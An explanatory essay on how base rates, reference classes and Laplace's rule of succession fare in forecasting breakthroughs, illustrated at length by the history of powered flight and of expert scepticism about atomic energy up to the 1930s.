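# When Base Rates Misjudged Breakthroughs, and When They Were Right

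## Base rates, reference classes and discontinuities

The base rate of an outcome is the share of past cases of a given kind in which it occurred. The full set of those cases is the reference class. If 60 out of 100 earlier teams finished a certain kind of project, the base rate of finishing is 60%. Forecasters often use base rates to judge predicted breakthroughs, such as a flying machine, a fusion power plant or a vaccine against a new virus. They look up how similar attempts fared and expect the new attempt to fare about the same. Some capable people have used this reasoning to dismiss inventions that arrived within a few years, while others have ignored it and waited decades for inventions that still don't exist.

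The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky supplied most of the vocabulary. A forecaster who takes the outside view predicts from the record of similar cases and sets aside the details of the case at hand. Taking the inside view means predicting from those details.

### The textbook project

The usual illustration is one of Kahneman's own failures. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls that after about a year the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

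Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this from the start, but had still written down a guess in line with everyone else's.

The team carried on regardless and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

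The members had extrapolated from the chapters they had already written, which were the easy ones, and which they wrote when they were most enthusiastic. They did not allow for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed, and could hardly have listed them in advance. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explain the arithmetic behind such overruns. A building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will occur can be large. With ten independent mishaps at 10% each, it is 65%. The planning fallacy is people's tendency to neglect this and plan as if nothing will go wrong.

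For repeated, similar projects, the outside view avoids the problem because the completion times of earlier projects already include the effect of whatever went wrong, so the forecaster doesn't need to predict specific mishaps. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives a small, clear example. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, but on average finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, their average answer was also one day before the deadline.

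The textbook story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Fox was recalling a handful of teams from memory, and Kahneman calls the close match between forecast and outcome "surely a fluke". Kahneman still defends using the class figure as a baseline prediction, the guess to make when one knows only what category a case belongs to. Details of the case then justify moving away from the baseline, by an amount that depends on how well such details have predicted outcomes before. If a publisher's first impressions of manuscripts have always been unrelated to sales, Kahneman and Tversky advise predicting average sales for every book, however good the latest one looks.

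### One event, many classes

All this assumes that the forecaster knows which class to use. Hajek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, describes the reference class problem, which is that the same event can be classified in various ways and its probability can change with the classification. For example, Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and bridges and tunnels 33.8% more. A railway tunnel belongs to both classes, so its predicted overrun depends on which one the forecaster uses.

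Flyvbjerg advises choosing a class broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the project, but these requirements conflict. To predict a new novel's sales, Kahneman and Tversky consider all hardcover novels, books on the same topic, and books by the same author. Hardcover novels as a whole provide plenty of data, but from books quite unlike the new one. The author's other books resemble it most, but there may be only three, and the new one's sales may fall outside their range.

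When two people disagree about a forecast, the freedom to choose a reference class can lead to what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls reference class tennis. Each side picks the class that suits its conclusion, and neither can show that its own class is the right one. For example, one side might compare the arrival of the internet to the invention of agriculture, and the other to the arrival of television. These classes lead to very different forecasts, yet both sides can honestly claim to be taking the outside view.

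Breakthroughs may have no good reference class. Kahneman and Tversky named the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as a question with little or no relevant base-rate data. Flyvbjerg concedes that a method built on precedent may miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent, and adds that new technologies make the class harder to choose. Writers still disagree about how far to trust the outside view in such cases, with the economist Robin Hanson for it and Yudkowsky against.

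### Counting when nothing has succeeded yet

A predicted breakthrough usually has a plain base rate of zero, since nobody has done it before. Taken literally, that would make every first achievement impossible. The rule of succession, a formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

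The derivation assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n trials with no successes, the formula gives 1/(n + 2), which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

Forecasts of breakthroughs mostly concern a span of years, so a waiting-time form is more useful. After n years without success, the chance of failing again next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that year fails too, the chance of failing in the year after it is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiply m of these fractions together and nearly everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) for m more years of failure. The chance of at least one success within m more years is therefore

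m / (n + m + 1).

Setting m equal to n + 1 gives a probability of one half. By this rule, something that has not happened in 50 years has an even chance of happening within the next 51.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses earthquakes as its example. Suppose a seismograph has run for ten years in a region without registering a quake. Under Laplace’s rule, treating each year as a trial, the chance of at least one quake in the next ten years is 10/21, or 48%.

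The answer also depends on the starting date. If old town records show that there was no quake in the 90 years before the seismograph either, n is 100 and the answer drops to 10/111, or 9%. Both calculations are correct, so the forecaster has to decide whether to count the earlier years. For a technology, that means deciding when serious attempts began.

The estimate also depends on the unit of trial. If the seismologist counts in decades, there has been one trial without a quake, so the chance of a quake in the next decade is 1/3. Counting in months gives 120/241, just under one half. Sevilla and Erdil trace the difference to the starting assumption. Someone who counts in decades has assumed, before seeing any data, a 1/2 chance of a quake in the first decade, while someone who counts in years has assumed 10/11. They recommend treating time as continuous, which gives a chance of t/(T + t)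 for the next t years after T years without a quake. In this case, the chance is exactly one half.

Measuring trials by effort instead of calendar time can change the answer much more than switching from years to months. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies the waiting-time form to the chance that some new technology wipes out humanity within a century. Counting 10,000 years of invention since the start of agriculture gives 1%, while counting only from about 1750 gives 28%. Keeping the 1750 start but using years of human life as the trials gives 62%, and using economic output gives 90%. These figures are higher because the coming century should contain more human life, and far more output, than the whole period since 1750, so most of the trials are still ahead. Similarly, when a research field's budget has grown tenfold, its early decades account for many of its years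 but few of its attempts.

The rule also has a known bias. With n = 0 it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for most hard problems. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that it would have given even odds in 2003 that the Gherkin, a London office tower finished that year, would collapse within a year. The essay instead uses 1/(n + M + 2), choosing M so that the first-year chance looks reasonable beside similar cases. With M = 48, the first-year chance is 2%, and after ten failures it is 1/60, compared with 1/12 under Laplace's rule. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, likewise treats the first-trial chance, the start date and the definition of a trial as inputs the forecaster must set openly.

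That bias makes the rule overestimate the chance of success, at least early on. Assuming that the chance stays constant can have the opposite effect, because researchers learn from failures and get better tools. If they have removed the obstacle that caused the earlier attempts to fail, those failures are weak evidence about the next try.

### Jumps and changes of pace

Many technologies improve gradually, so an advance can be judged by how far ahead of the past trend it came. A discontinuity is an advance well ahead of that trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, has searched the history of technology for these sudden jumps. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts each advance into years of progress at the past rate. Suppose some quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800.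 The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the past rate but took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because of that subtraction, a field that stalls for a century and then makes up the lost century at once has no discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly breaks from it, and it lists ten events that were both large and robust. The result also depends on the metric, since an invention may jump ahead on speed and make no difference to cost.

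A jump is different from a lasting change in the rate of progress, but a single data point can't show which has happened. The rise from 600 to 800 might be a single jump, after which the quantity goes back to gaining two units a year and reaches 810 five years later. It might also be the start of growth at 40 units a year, which would bring it to 1,000 in the same time. AI Impacts generally waits for a second fast step before treating the faster pace as the new trend. Land speed records changed pace with hardly any jump. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight-line trend through the whole series.

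### Three grounds for doubt

Sceptics of a breakthrough tend to sound alike, but their arguments may be quite different. If nobody has climbed a certain mountain, for example, one sceptic might count 20 failed expeditions and use Laplace's rule to give the next a 1 in 22 chance of success. Another might extrapolate the trend in the highest point reached, which has risen by 20 metres a year, and conclude that the remaining 600 metres will take 30 years. A third might claim a physical limit, saying that the air near the top is too thin to keep a climber alive.

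The count and the trend both rest on the past record. The physical limit is a mechanism argument, an inside-view argument that something is possible or impossible because of how it works. If sound, it would hold even if nobody had ever tried the climb. A sceptic who relies on it is not using the outside view, so its failure is not a failure of the outside view.

A new development can also weaken each of the three arguments in a different way. Suppose a new expedition brings bottled oxygen. If thin air turned the earlier parties back, their failures no longer count for much, but if avalanches did, the failures count almost as much as before. The trend described how fast climbers gained height without oxygen, and may not apply to climbers who have it. The claim about thin air may still be true of climbers without oxygen, but it is not relevant to this expedition.

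An optimist can also argue from a trend, and a sceptic from a physical limit. For decades, computer processors got steadily faster at performing one operation after another. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on LessWrong, compares two forecasts of this trend. The outside view was that the growth had survived several changes in the underlying hardware and would probably survive the next. The inside view was that heat would stop the growth around 2005, because the energy used per operation was not falling as fast as the number of operations per second was rising. The growth stopped in 2004, close to the inside view's forecast.

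### Judging a forecast afterwards

That seems to support the mechanism argument, but only if someone made the forecast beforehand, and readers of the essay asked whether anyone had. One software developer remembered no general expectation of a wall, while another remembered that it had been obvious in their circles. A researcher then checked the chip industry's published roadmaps, in which engineers had warned, with quite accurate dates, of problems that had no known manufacturable solution. The researcher found nobody predicting that progress would stop. The 2001 to 2005 editions still listed processor speeds that turned out to be far too high, though their publishers described such figures as targets. The engineers deserve credit for a good warning, but not for a correct prediction.

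We should judge a forecast by the evidence available when it was made, including public facts and anything the forecaster could have learned by asking, and by how confident the forecaster claimed to be. When an event happens, it refutes a forecast that called it impossible, but not one that gave it a 10% chance, since about one in ten such events should happen. If a rival had said 60%, the outcome would still favour the rival's forecast by six to one. That is a reason to move towards the rival's view, but it is far from proof that 10% was unreasonable.

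Forecasts are easier to judge as a set than one at a time. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each and five of them happen, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the chance of five or more is about 1 in 600. Flyvbjerg applies the same logic to construction budgets. A 45% cost overrun on one railway may be bad luck. But if forecasters were making honest, random errors, overruns and savings would roughly cancel out across many projects, and they don't. Cost forecasts also didn't improve over the 70 years covered by Flyvbjerg's data. Flyvbjerg blames part of this on optimism and the rest on deliberate deception by promoters, who publish lower cost forecasts than they believe in order to win funding.

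The set of cases must also be a fair sample. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be remembered or collected. People repeat for a century the story of an expert who declared a machine impossible shortly before somebody built it, but they rarely record who doubted a machine that never worked.

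## Powered flight, 1896 to 1908

Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American astronomers, has become the standard example of such an expert. In an article of 22 October 1903, he argued that nobody could make a practical flying machine out of known materials and forces. Eight weeks later Orville and Wilbur Wright, who built bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, flew a powered airplane near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Newcomb based his argument partly on a record of failure and partly on a law of mechanics, and the two should be judged separately.

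### The record a sceptic could cite

The Wrights described that record in a 1908 article for The Century. Between 1885 and 1900 experimenters were busier than ever, and for a time many people hoped that flight was close. Then the inventor Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000. A machine that Clément Ader built with French government money failed. Otto Lilienthal, a German who had made some 2,000 glides, died after a fall in 1896, and the English engineer Percy Pilcher later died in a glider crash. The public came to see people who believed in flight as no different from the inventors of perpetual motion machines.

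Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had the best results with engines. In May 1896 he launched an unpiloted steam-driven model over the Potomac River. It weighed about 30 pounds and had a wingspan of 12 to 13 feet. According to *The Langley Aerodrome* (Langley, 1902), the model flew for a minute and a half, covered more than half a mile and settled gently on the water when its steam ran out. Another model flew about three-quarters of a mile that November.

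The War Department then gave Langley $50,000 towards a version that could carry a pilot. According to Linda Hall Library's *Langley's Aerodrome*, it had a 50-foot wingspan and a 52-horsepower engine, and weighed 750 pounds with its pilot. On 7 October 1903 a catapult on a houseboat launched it, and it plunged into the river. It crashed again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew. The Army refused to pay for more trials and predicted in its final report, quoted in *Rebuilding a Reputation*, that a useful machine would still take experts years of work and thousands of dollars.

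Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate of how likely powered flight should have seemed to an observer of this record in late 1903. If we count from 1804, when the English squire George Cayley launched a small glider that, according to *The Achievement of Flight*, already had the fixed wings, body and tail of a modern aeroplane, there had been 99 years without success. The chance of success within five more years is then 5/105, or about 5%. If we count only from 1885, when serious attempts became common, it is 5/24, or about 21%. On either estimate, an observer could reasonably have bet against flight by 1908, but not ruled it out.

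### Newcomb's scaling argument

Newcomb treated the question of powered flight as nearly settled because a flying machine's weight grows faster than its wing area. Doubling every dimension gives the wings four times the area but the machine eight times the volume, and therefore eight times the weight. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible flying machine would be the first to succeed.

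Newcomb's 1903 article, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, illustrates this with a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch case, which can carry a button around a room. Suppose the machine weighs 1 gram and the button 4, so the wings can hold up 5 grams. At double the size, the wings hold up 20 grams and the machine weighs 8, which leaves 12 grams, or three buttons. At four times the size, it can carry four buttons. At five times, the wings hold up 125 grams, which is only the machine's own weight, so it can carry nothing. Newcomb doubted that a machine of any size could carry a person.

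The calculation is correct if the speed stays the same. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so the machine that is five times as large can carry its full share of 125 buttons if it flies √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. Larger machines of the same design have a higher wing loading, the weight each square foot of wing supports, so they need to fly faster. Newcomb knew this and conceded that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second.

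Flying faster takes more power per pound, and engines were getting lighter. The engineer Octave Chanute, introducing Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), said that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years, and that petrol engines were down to between 12½ and 15. If drag stays in proportion to weight, the power needed per pound grows with the square root of size. A sixfold improvement in engines could therefore support a machine 36 times as large in every dimension, as long as its frame didn't break.

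Newcomb's law does matter for the frame. When a machine is doubled in every dimension, each spar has four times the cross-section but must carry eight times the load. The inventor Alexander Graham Bell replied that a builder could change the design instead of enlarging it, in effect by joining many small machines together. Newcomb accepted this and limited the law to machines built on the same model, but wondered how anyone would combine the forces of the small machines.

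Chanute had already built a glider with one wing above the other, braced like a bridge, and the Wrights adopted the arrangement. In 1901 Newcomb wrote that a man-carrying machine might be possible if someone found a metal so light and stiff that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as rigid as a board and weigh no more than a ton. That is roughly half a pound per square foot. The Wrights' glider of that summer, made of wood, cloth and wire, carried a man and weighed 100 pounds with 308 square feet of wing, or about a third of a pound per square foot.

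Some of Newcomb's claims were already wrong when they appeared. The 1901 article predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect, but Langley's 30-pound model had flown five years before. In 1903 Newcomb asked how a pilot could land if a machine held up by its speed would fall as soon as it slowed down, but Lilienthal had already landed some 2,000 times. The Wrights' 1901 glider flew at about 35 feet per second, far below the several hundred that Newcomb imagined, and the brothers had landed their previous glider at more than 20 miles an hour without injury.

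Newcomb's 1903 argument applied only to long-distance flight using known substances, machinery and forces. The physicist Ernest Rutherford later limited his dismissal of atomic power in a similar way. Newcomb thought the twentieth century might reveal natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than birds. Books of bad predictions quote him as calling flight "utterly impossible", but Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that nobody has given a source for the phrase.

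Even allowing for these limits, Newcomb's forecast was wrong. He called the demonstration as complete as that of any physical fact could be, and suggested that flight might have to wait for a material a hundred times as strong as steel. The Wrights used ordinary materials and a petrol engine, and by October 1905 they had flown 24 miles without landing. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) quoted Newcomb after a pilot had flown from St. Louis to New York by way of Chicago. In 1919 two airmen flew nonstop across the Atlantic, which AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity in the speed of crossing it.

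### How much of this was a base rate

The scaling law is an argument about mechanism rather than a base rate, but Newcomb also made a claim about the past. He wrote that, by an "almost universal rule", people never solved a problem that had defeated their predecessors unless they first discovered something their predecessors had no conception of. His examples were squaring the circle, trisecting an angle and doubling a cube, which mathematicians had attempted for thousands of years before proving them impossible with the permitted methods. The 1901 article added a recent attempt, paid for by Congress, to make rain in Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky.

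That is an outside view, but Newcomb didn't count anything. The class, which the 1901 article describes as wonders "long sought and never found", also has a selection effect. Any wonder that somebody finds drops out of it, so its success rate is always zero. A fairer test would list the problems people had long failed to solve by, say, 1700, and count how many people solved later. One success would be finding longitude at sea, which the clockmaker John Harrison managed in the eighteenth century with a much better clock.

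Wilbur Wright gave another reason in his lecture why the record of flight looked worse than its prospects. A boat with engines of 1,000 horsepower might go 40 miles an hour, and would still go 4 with a single horsepower, so shipbuilders could begin with feeble machines and improve them. An aeroplane that flies at 50 miles an hour on 1,000 horsepower might need 500 just to stay up, and with less it can't fly at all. Attempts at powered flight could therefore keep failing completely while engines, wings and methods of control were all improving.

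### The million-year editorial

*The New York Times* was even more pessimistic, for a different reason. Its editorial of 9 October 1903, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, appeared two days after Langley's first crash, and much of it mocks the pilot's cork jacket. It grants that Langley's mathematics was probably right but suggests that builders could never make a machine accurately enough to match the calculations.

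The famous passage compares invention with the evolution of birds. The writer supposes that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flyer, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics might then need between one million and ten million years to produce a flying machine. The writer multiplies both figures by a thousand, apparently reasoning that a bird helps its own development by trying to fly, whereas wood and metal are passive. No calculation supports that multiplier, and birds don't evolve through their efforts to fly.

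The comparison fails even without that mistake. An inventor can find out why a wing broke and build a better one the same month, while natural selection depends on chance variations spreading over generations. The same reasoning would have ruled out the railway, since fast-running animals also took a very long time to evolve, yet engineers produced fast locomotives within decades. Funnell (2025), in *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years*, notes that the Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial. But the editorial is a joke built on an analogy, so it is weak evidence of how well base rates work.

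### What the Wrights had found out

In September 1901, the month Newcomb's first article appeared, Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago that, in his view, earlier attempts at flight had failed for lack of control. People could already build good enough wings and light enough engines, he said. Maxim's 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground, but Maxim could not balance or steer it. Hardly anyone had practised control, either. Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, a few seconds at a time.

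Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his weight. This works poorly on a larger machine, because gusts push harder on larger wings while the pilot is no heavier. The Wrights instead let the pilot twist the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, which tilted the machine left or right. A movable surface in front pointed the nose up or down.

In 1901, twisting the wings unexpectedly turned the machine the wrong way. The wing at the steeper angle met more resistance and slowed down, so it dropped instead of rising. A fixed vertical fin at the back made the problem worse. The brothers eventually replaced it with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting of the wings, which gave them control about all three axes.

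Their other problem was lift. Designers of the time calculated it as

lift = k × V² × S × C,

where V is the wind speed in miles per hour and S the wing area in square feet. The constant k, called Smeaton's coefficient, is the pressure in pounds that a wind of one mile an hour exerts on a square foot of flat surface facing it. C is the fraction of that pressure that a curved wing receives at a given angle. The accepted values were 0.005 for k and, from Lilienthal's tables, 0.545 for C at three degrees. For the 1901 glider in a 17-mile wind, these give 0.005 × 289 × 308 × 0.545, or about 243 pounds. The glider and its pilot weighed 240, so it should just have flown.

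In fact such a wind wouldn't hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. By Wilbur's estimates, the brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, Smeaton's coefficient was at least 20% too high, and Lilienthal's figure was nearly 50% too high. Correcting all three brings the calculated lift down to about 100 pounds. Interference between the upper and lower wings probably reduced it further.

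The brothers were badly discouraged. Orville later recalled Wilbur saying that men would not fly within a thousand years. Wilbur's own account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, gives a milder prediction that people would fly one day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". This too is a recollection, and within weeks Wilbur was telling the Chicago engineers that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone had solved the problem of balance. Still, his prediction shows that detailed knowledge doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Wilbur knew as much about gliders as anyone alive, but after two seasons of slow progress he didn't yet know why it was slow.

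That winter the brothers built a wind tunnel in their workshop and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. A square plate seemed to receive more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, and they almost disbelieved this result because it contradicted all earlier measurements. To check it, they made a weathervane from two plates set 80 degrees apart. If the earlier tables were right, the vane would point straight into the wind, with each plate at 40 degrees. Their own table predicted that it would swing aside until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees, and it did.

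The Wrights designed a new glider from these measurements and made nearly 1,000 flights with it in September and October 1902, some longer than 600 feet and some in winds of 36 miles an hour. They could then calculate what a powered machine would need, and planned for a total weight of 600 pounds and an engine of eight horsepower. The engine turned out stronger than expected, which allowed them to add 150 pounds of reinforcement. Marine engineers had only rules of thumb for propellers, so the Wrights designed their own from theory. Their propellers produced about a third more useful work than Maxim's or Langley's. On 17 December 1903 the machine made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet.

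A careful outsider could have known much of this beforehand, though not the wind-tunnel tables, which the brothers still hadn't published in 1908. The Western Society of Engineers had printed Wilbur's lecture, and in March 1903 a writer named Nimführ described the 1902 glider in German. His account, which Ptak (2020) quotes in part, reports some 700 flights, the longest covering 189 metres in 26 seconds, and a prompt response to the rudder. Nimführ called the glider a "very significant advance" that now needed an engine. Engines of about the right weight already existed, and Langley's models had flown under their own power. Seven months before Newcomb's second article, anyone who knew these facts had good reason to think powered flight was quite likely within a few years.

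### Were Langley's crashes evidence against the Wrights?

To many people the crashes must have looked like strong evidence that the Wrights would fail too. A famous scientist had failed to fly with $50,000 of public money, and the Wrights were two bicycle makers who, by Orville's reckoning, spent less than $1,000 in cash. That reasoning takes well-funded experts as the reference class, and it would be sound if the main obstacle to flight had been a lack of money or scientific training.

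In an interview reprinted in *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* (1903), Langley insisted that the engine had worked perfectly and that the catapult had dragged the machine downwards as it left the track. Engineers who later studied the design mostly blame the frame, which was so flexible that the wings twisted under load. Langley had made the mistake that Newcomb's law warned against. The curator Peter Jakab, quoted in Air & Space's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*, says that Langley simply enlarged the successful models about four times without allowing for how much faster the loads would grow.

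Unlike Langley, the Wrights had tested their structure at full size, with a man on board, hundreds of times. They built a machine that depended on its pilot, and learned to control it before adding an engine. Langley wanted a machine that would right itself automatically, and the pilot he put aboard had never flown. Neither of Langley's crashes showed whether a machine of that weight could stay up or whether a pilot could steer it, because his machine never got properly into the air.

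Langley's crashes should have changed estimates only a little. Suppose an observer thought powered flight had a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and that an untried machine like Langley's would crash at its first launch 80% of the time if flight was that close and 100% of the time if it wasn't. After the first crash, the observer's estimate should fall to 44%. Someone who also knew about the Wrights' 1902 glider should have lowered their estimate of the Wrights' chances even less.

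### Five years of disbelief

The flights of December 1903 persuaded almost nobody. Only five people besides the brothers saw them, and the Associated Press's man in Dayton turned the story down, as Fred Kelly, the Wrights' authorised biographer, recounts in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*. The next spring the brothers invited newspapers to a cow pasture outside Dayton, where the wind dropped, the engine misfired and about a dozen reporters saw a hop of about sixty feet. One or two came back the next day and were similarly disappointed, and then the press lost interest. *Gleanings in Bee Culture* was the first magazine to report that men could fly. Its publisher, A. I. Root, watched one of the brothers fly a full circle in September 1904.

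Some editors didn't understand that the Wrights were doing anything new. Alberto Santos-Dumont had already steered a powered balloon around the Eiffel Tower, so flying a circle around a pasture sounded unimpressive. Others knew how an airplane differed from a balloon and assumed that the story had to be false. In late 1905, soon after the 24-mile flight, the War Department told the brothers that it would take no action until somebody produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator. The editors of *Scientific American* ignored an eyewitness account that Root had offered them, and wrote that December that the only successful flying of the year had been by balloon.

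The Wrights' claim was easy to check. That same month Henry Weaver, an Ohio businessman acting for a member of the French Aero Club, went to Dayton and spoke to a banker's family, the tenants across the road from the pasture and a neighbouring farmer, who had all seen the flights. A sceptic might have begun with a 1 in 100 chance that the Wrights had really flown. If witnesses were ten times as likely to report flights if the Wrights had flown as if they hadn't, two independent reports would bring the odds to about even and three to about ten to one. Weaver was convinced and wrote at once to Paris. Several Frenchmen were hoping to be first themselves, and after the club argued late into the night, nearly all its members remained sceptical.

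Anyone who read Weaver's letter should have changed their mind by the end of 1905. People who knew only the newspapers had a better excuse for doubting the Wrights. Kelly shows that the brothers welcomed visitors at the pasture, but they discouraged photographs, and they did not fly at all between October 1905 and May 1908 while they tried to sell the machine. Inventors who claim an astonishing result and then stop demonstrating it are usually wrong or dishonest. As late as November 1907, Ernest Archdeacon, a leading French promoter of aviation, publicly doubted that the brothers had been first to fly, according to a letter from Chanute to Wilbur Wright.

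Many European doubters were not convinced until Wilbur flew in public at Le Mans in August 1908. *Scientific American* had accepted the brothers' claims in the spring of 1906, after writing to eyewitnesses. In May 1908 the brothers went back to North Carolina to practise, and reporters found them. According to a chronology by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the magazine then declared that there could be "no further doubt" that they could fly. They were using their 1905 machine with a few alterations, and did not attempt any long flights that month.

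## The nuclear chain reaction, 1903 to 1942

Until the end of 1938, physicists who doubted atomic power were doubting something nobody knew how to release on a useful scale, whereas anyone who doubted the Wright brothers by 1905 was doubting a machine that already flew. The process that eventually worked was a nuclear chain reaction, in which one atomic nucleus splits and throws out particles that split others, which throw out more particles. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi started, controlled and shut off the first man-made chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, notes that this was nine years after Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine".

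### Energy without a trigger

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces expert opinion over the four decades before 1939. Optimists about atomic energy had strong evidence that the energy existed. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. The same year the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might lack only a detonator. By 1915 Soddy estimated that radioactive elements gave out nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had ever got from the same weight of matter.

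Soddy also saw that a radioactive atom, unlike a molecule of dynamite, does not set off its neighbours when it breaks up. Rutherford pointed out in 1914 that nobody could make radioactive atoms decay faster, either. These obstacles blocked every scheme for atomic power until 1939.

Weighing atoms gave more evidence of the energy inside them. In 1922 Francis Aston, who had built an instrument to weigh atoms precisely, told the British Association that four hydrogen atoms weigh more than the helium atom they could form. With the figures then in use, the four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.032 (4 × 1.008) and the helium atom weighs 4, so 0.8% of the mass would turn into energy. Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back. He was describing fusion, whereas Fermi's reactor used fission.

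The American physicist Robert Millikan used the same kind of data in 1928 to argue the opposite. Medium-weight nuclei hold together most tightly, so only heavy elements can release energy by breaking up. These elements make up less than 1% of all matter, and Millikan said that most of the rest was already in its "state of maximum stability". His physics was right but didn't support his conclusion. As Badash and colleagues observe, 1% of the Earth's crust is a very large amount of material, and Millikan had left out fusion. He also believed, though no measurement could confirm it, that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork".

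None of these arguments could show when atomic energy would arrive. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought it might come soon or take a century. Two years later the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the moon.

### The arithmetic of "moonshine"

In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, fired protons, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, at a lithium target. Some of the lithium nuclei split in two, and each split released about 17 million electron volts (MeV). An electron volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, and a chemical reaction releases only a few electron volts per molecule. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes the newspaper Reynolds's as saying that the electrical power available to mankind "may be multiplied 160 times". The figure may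 have come from dividing 17 million by the roughly 100,000 volts used to accelerate each proton. If so, it leaves out the energy used on protons that missed.

Rutherford estimated that only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. Accelerating that many protons through one million volts would take 100 million MeV and release 17 MeV, so the energy put in would be about six million times the energy released. Protons accelerated through only 20,000 volts also released 17 MeV when they split a nucleus, but they did so far less often. Even at the same rate, the energy put in would have been more than 100,000 times the energy released.

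The American physicist Ernest Lawrence called this "purely a matter of marksmanship". But nobody can aim at a single nucleus. A proton can hit one only by chance, and the nucleus repels it because both are positively charged. The proton also loses energy to the electrons it passes, and nearly always stops before it hits a nucleus.

Rutherford gave his verdict on atomic energy to the British Association in September 1933, and newspapers reported it differently. In the New York papers, he said that anyone who claimed to be able to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. *The Times* of London left out that limit and applied the remark to anyone who "looked for a source of power in the transformation of the atoms", according to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. In New Zealand, the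 Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) went further and reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

Rutherford's remark was true with the limit, which resembles Newcomb's restriction of his argument to known means, but false as a forecast about every method anyone might ever find. Even in *The Times*, though, Rutherford was discussing proton experiments, which is why *Advent calendar #23* defends the remark as perfectly reasonable in context.

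Other experts were at least as pessimistic. A Pittsburgh newspaper reported in December 1934 that Albert Einstein thought efforts to release atomic energy were fruitless. Einstein once compared them to shooting in the dark at birds in a country with few birds. In January 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

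The sceptics of 1933 were right about protons, but they had much less reason to think that nobody would find a better method. James Chadwick, also at Cambridge, had discovered the neutron only the year before. A neutron weighs about as much as a proton but has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it.

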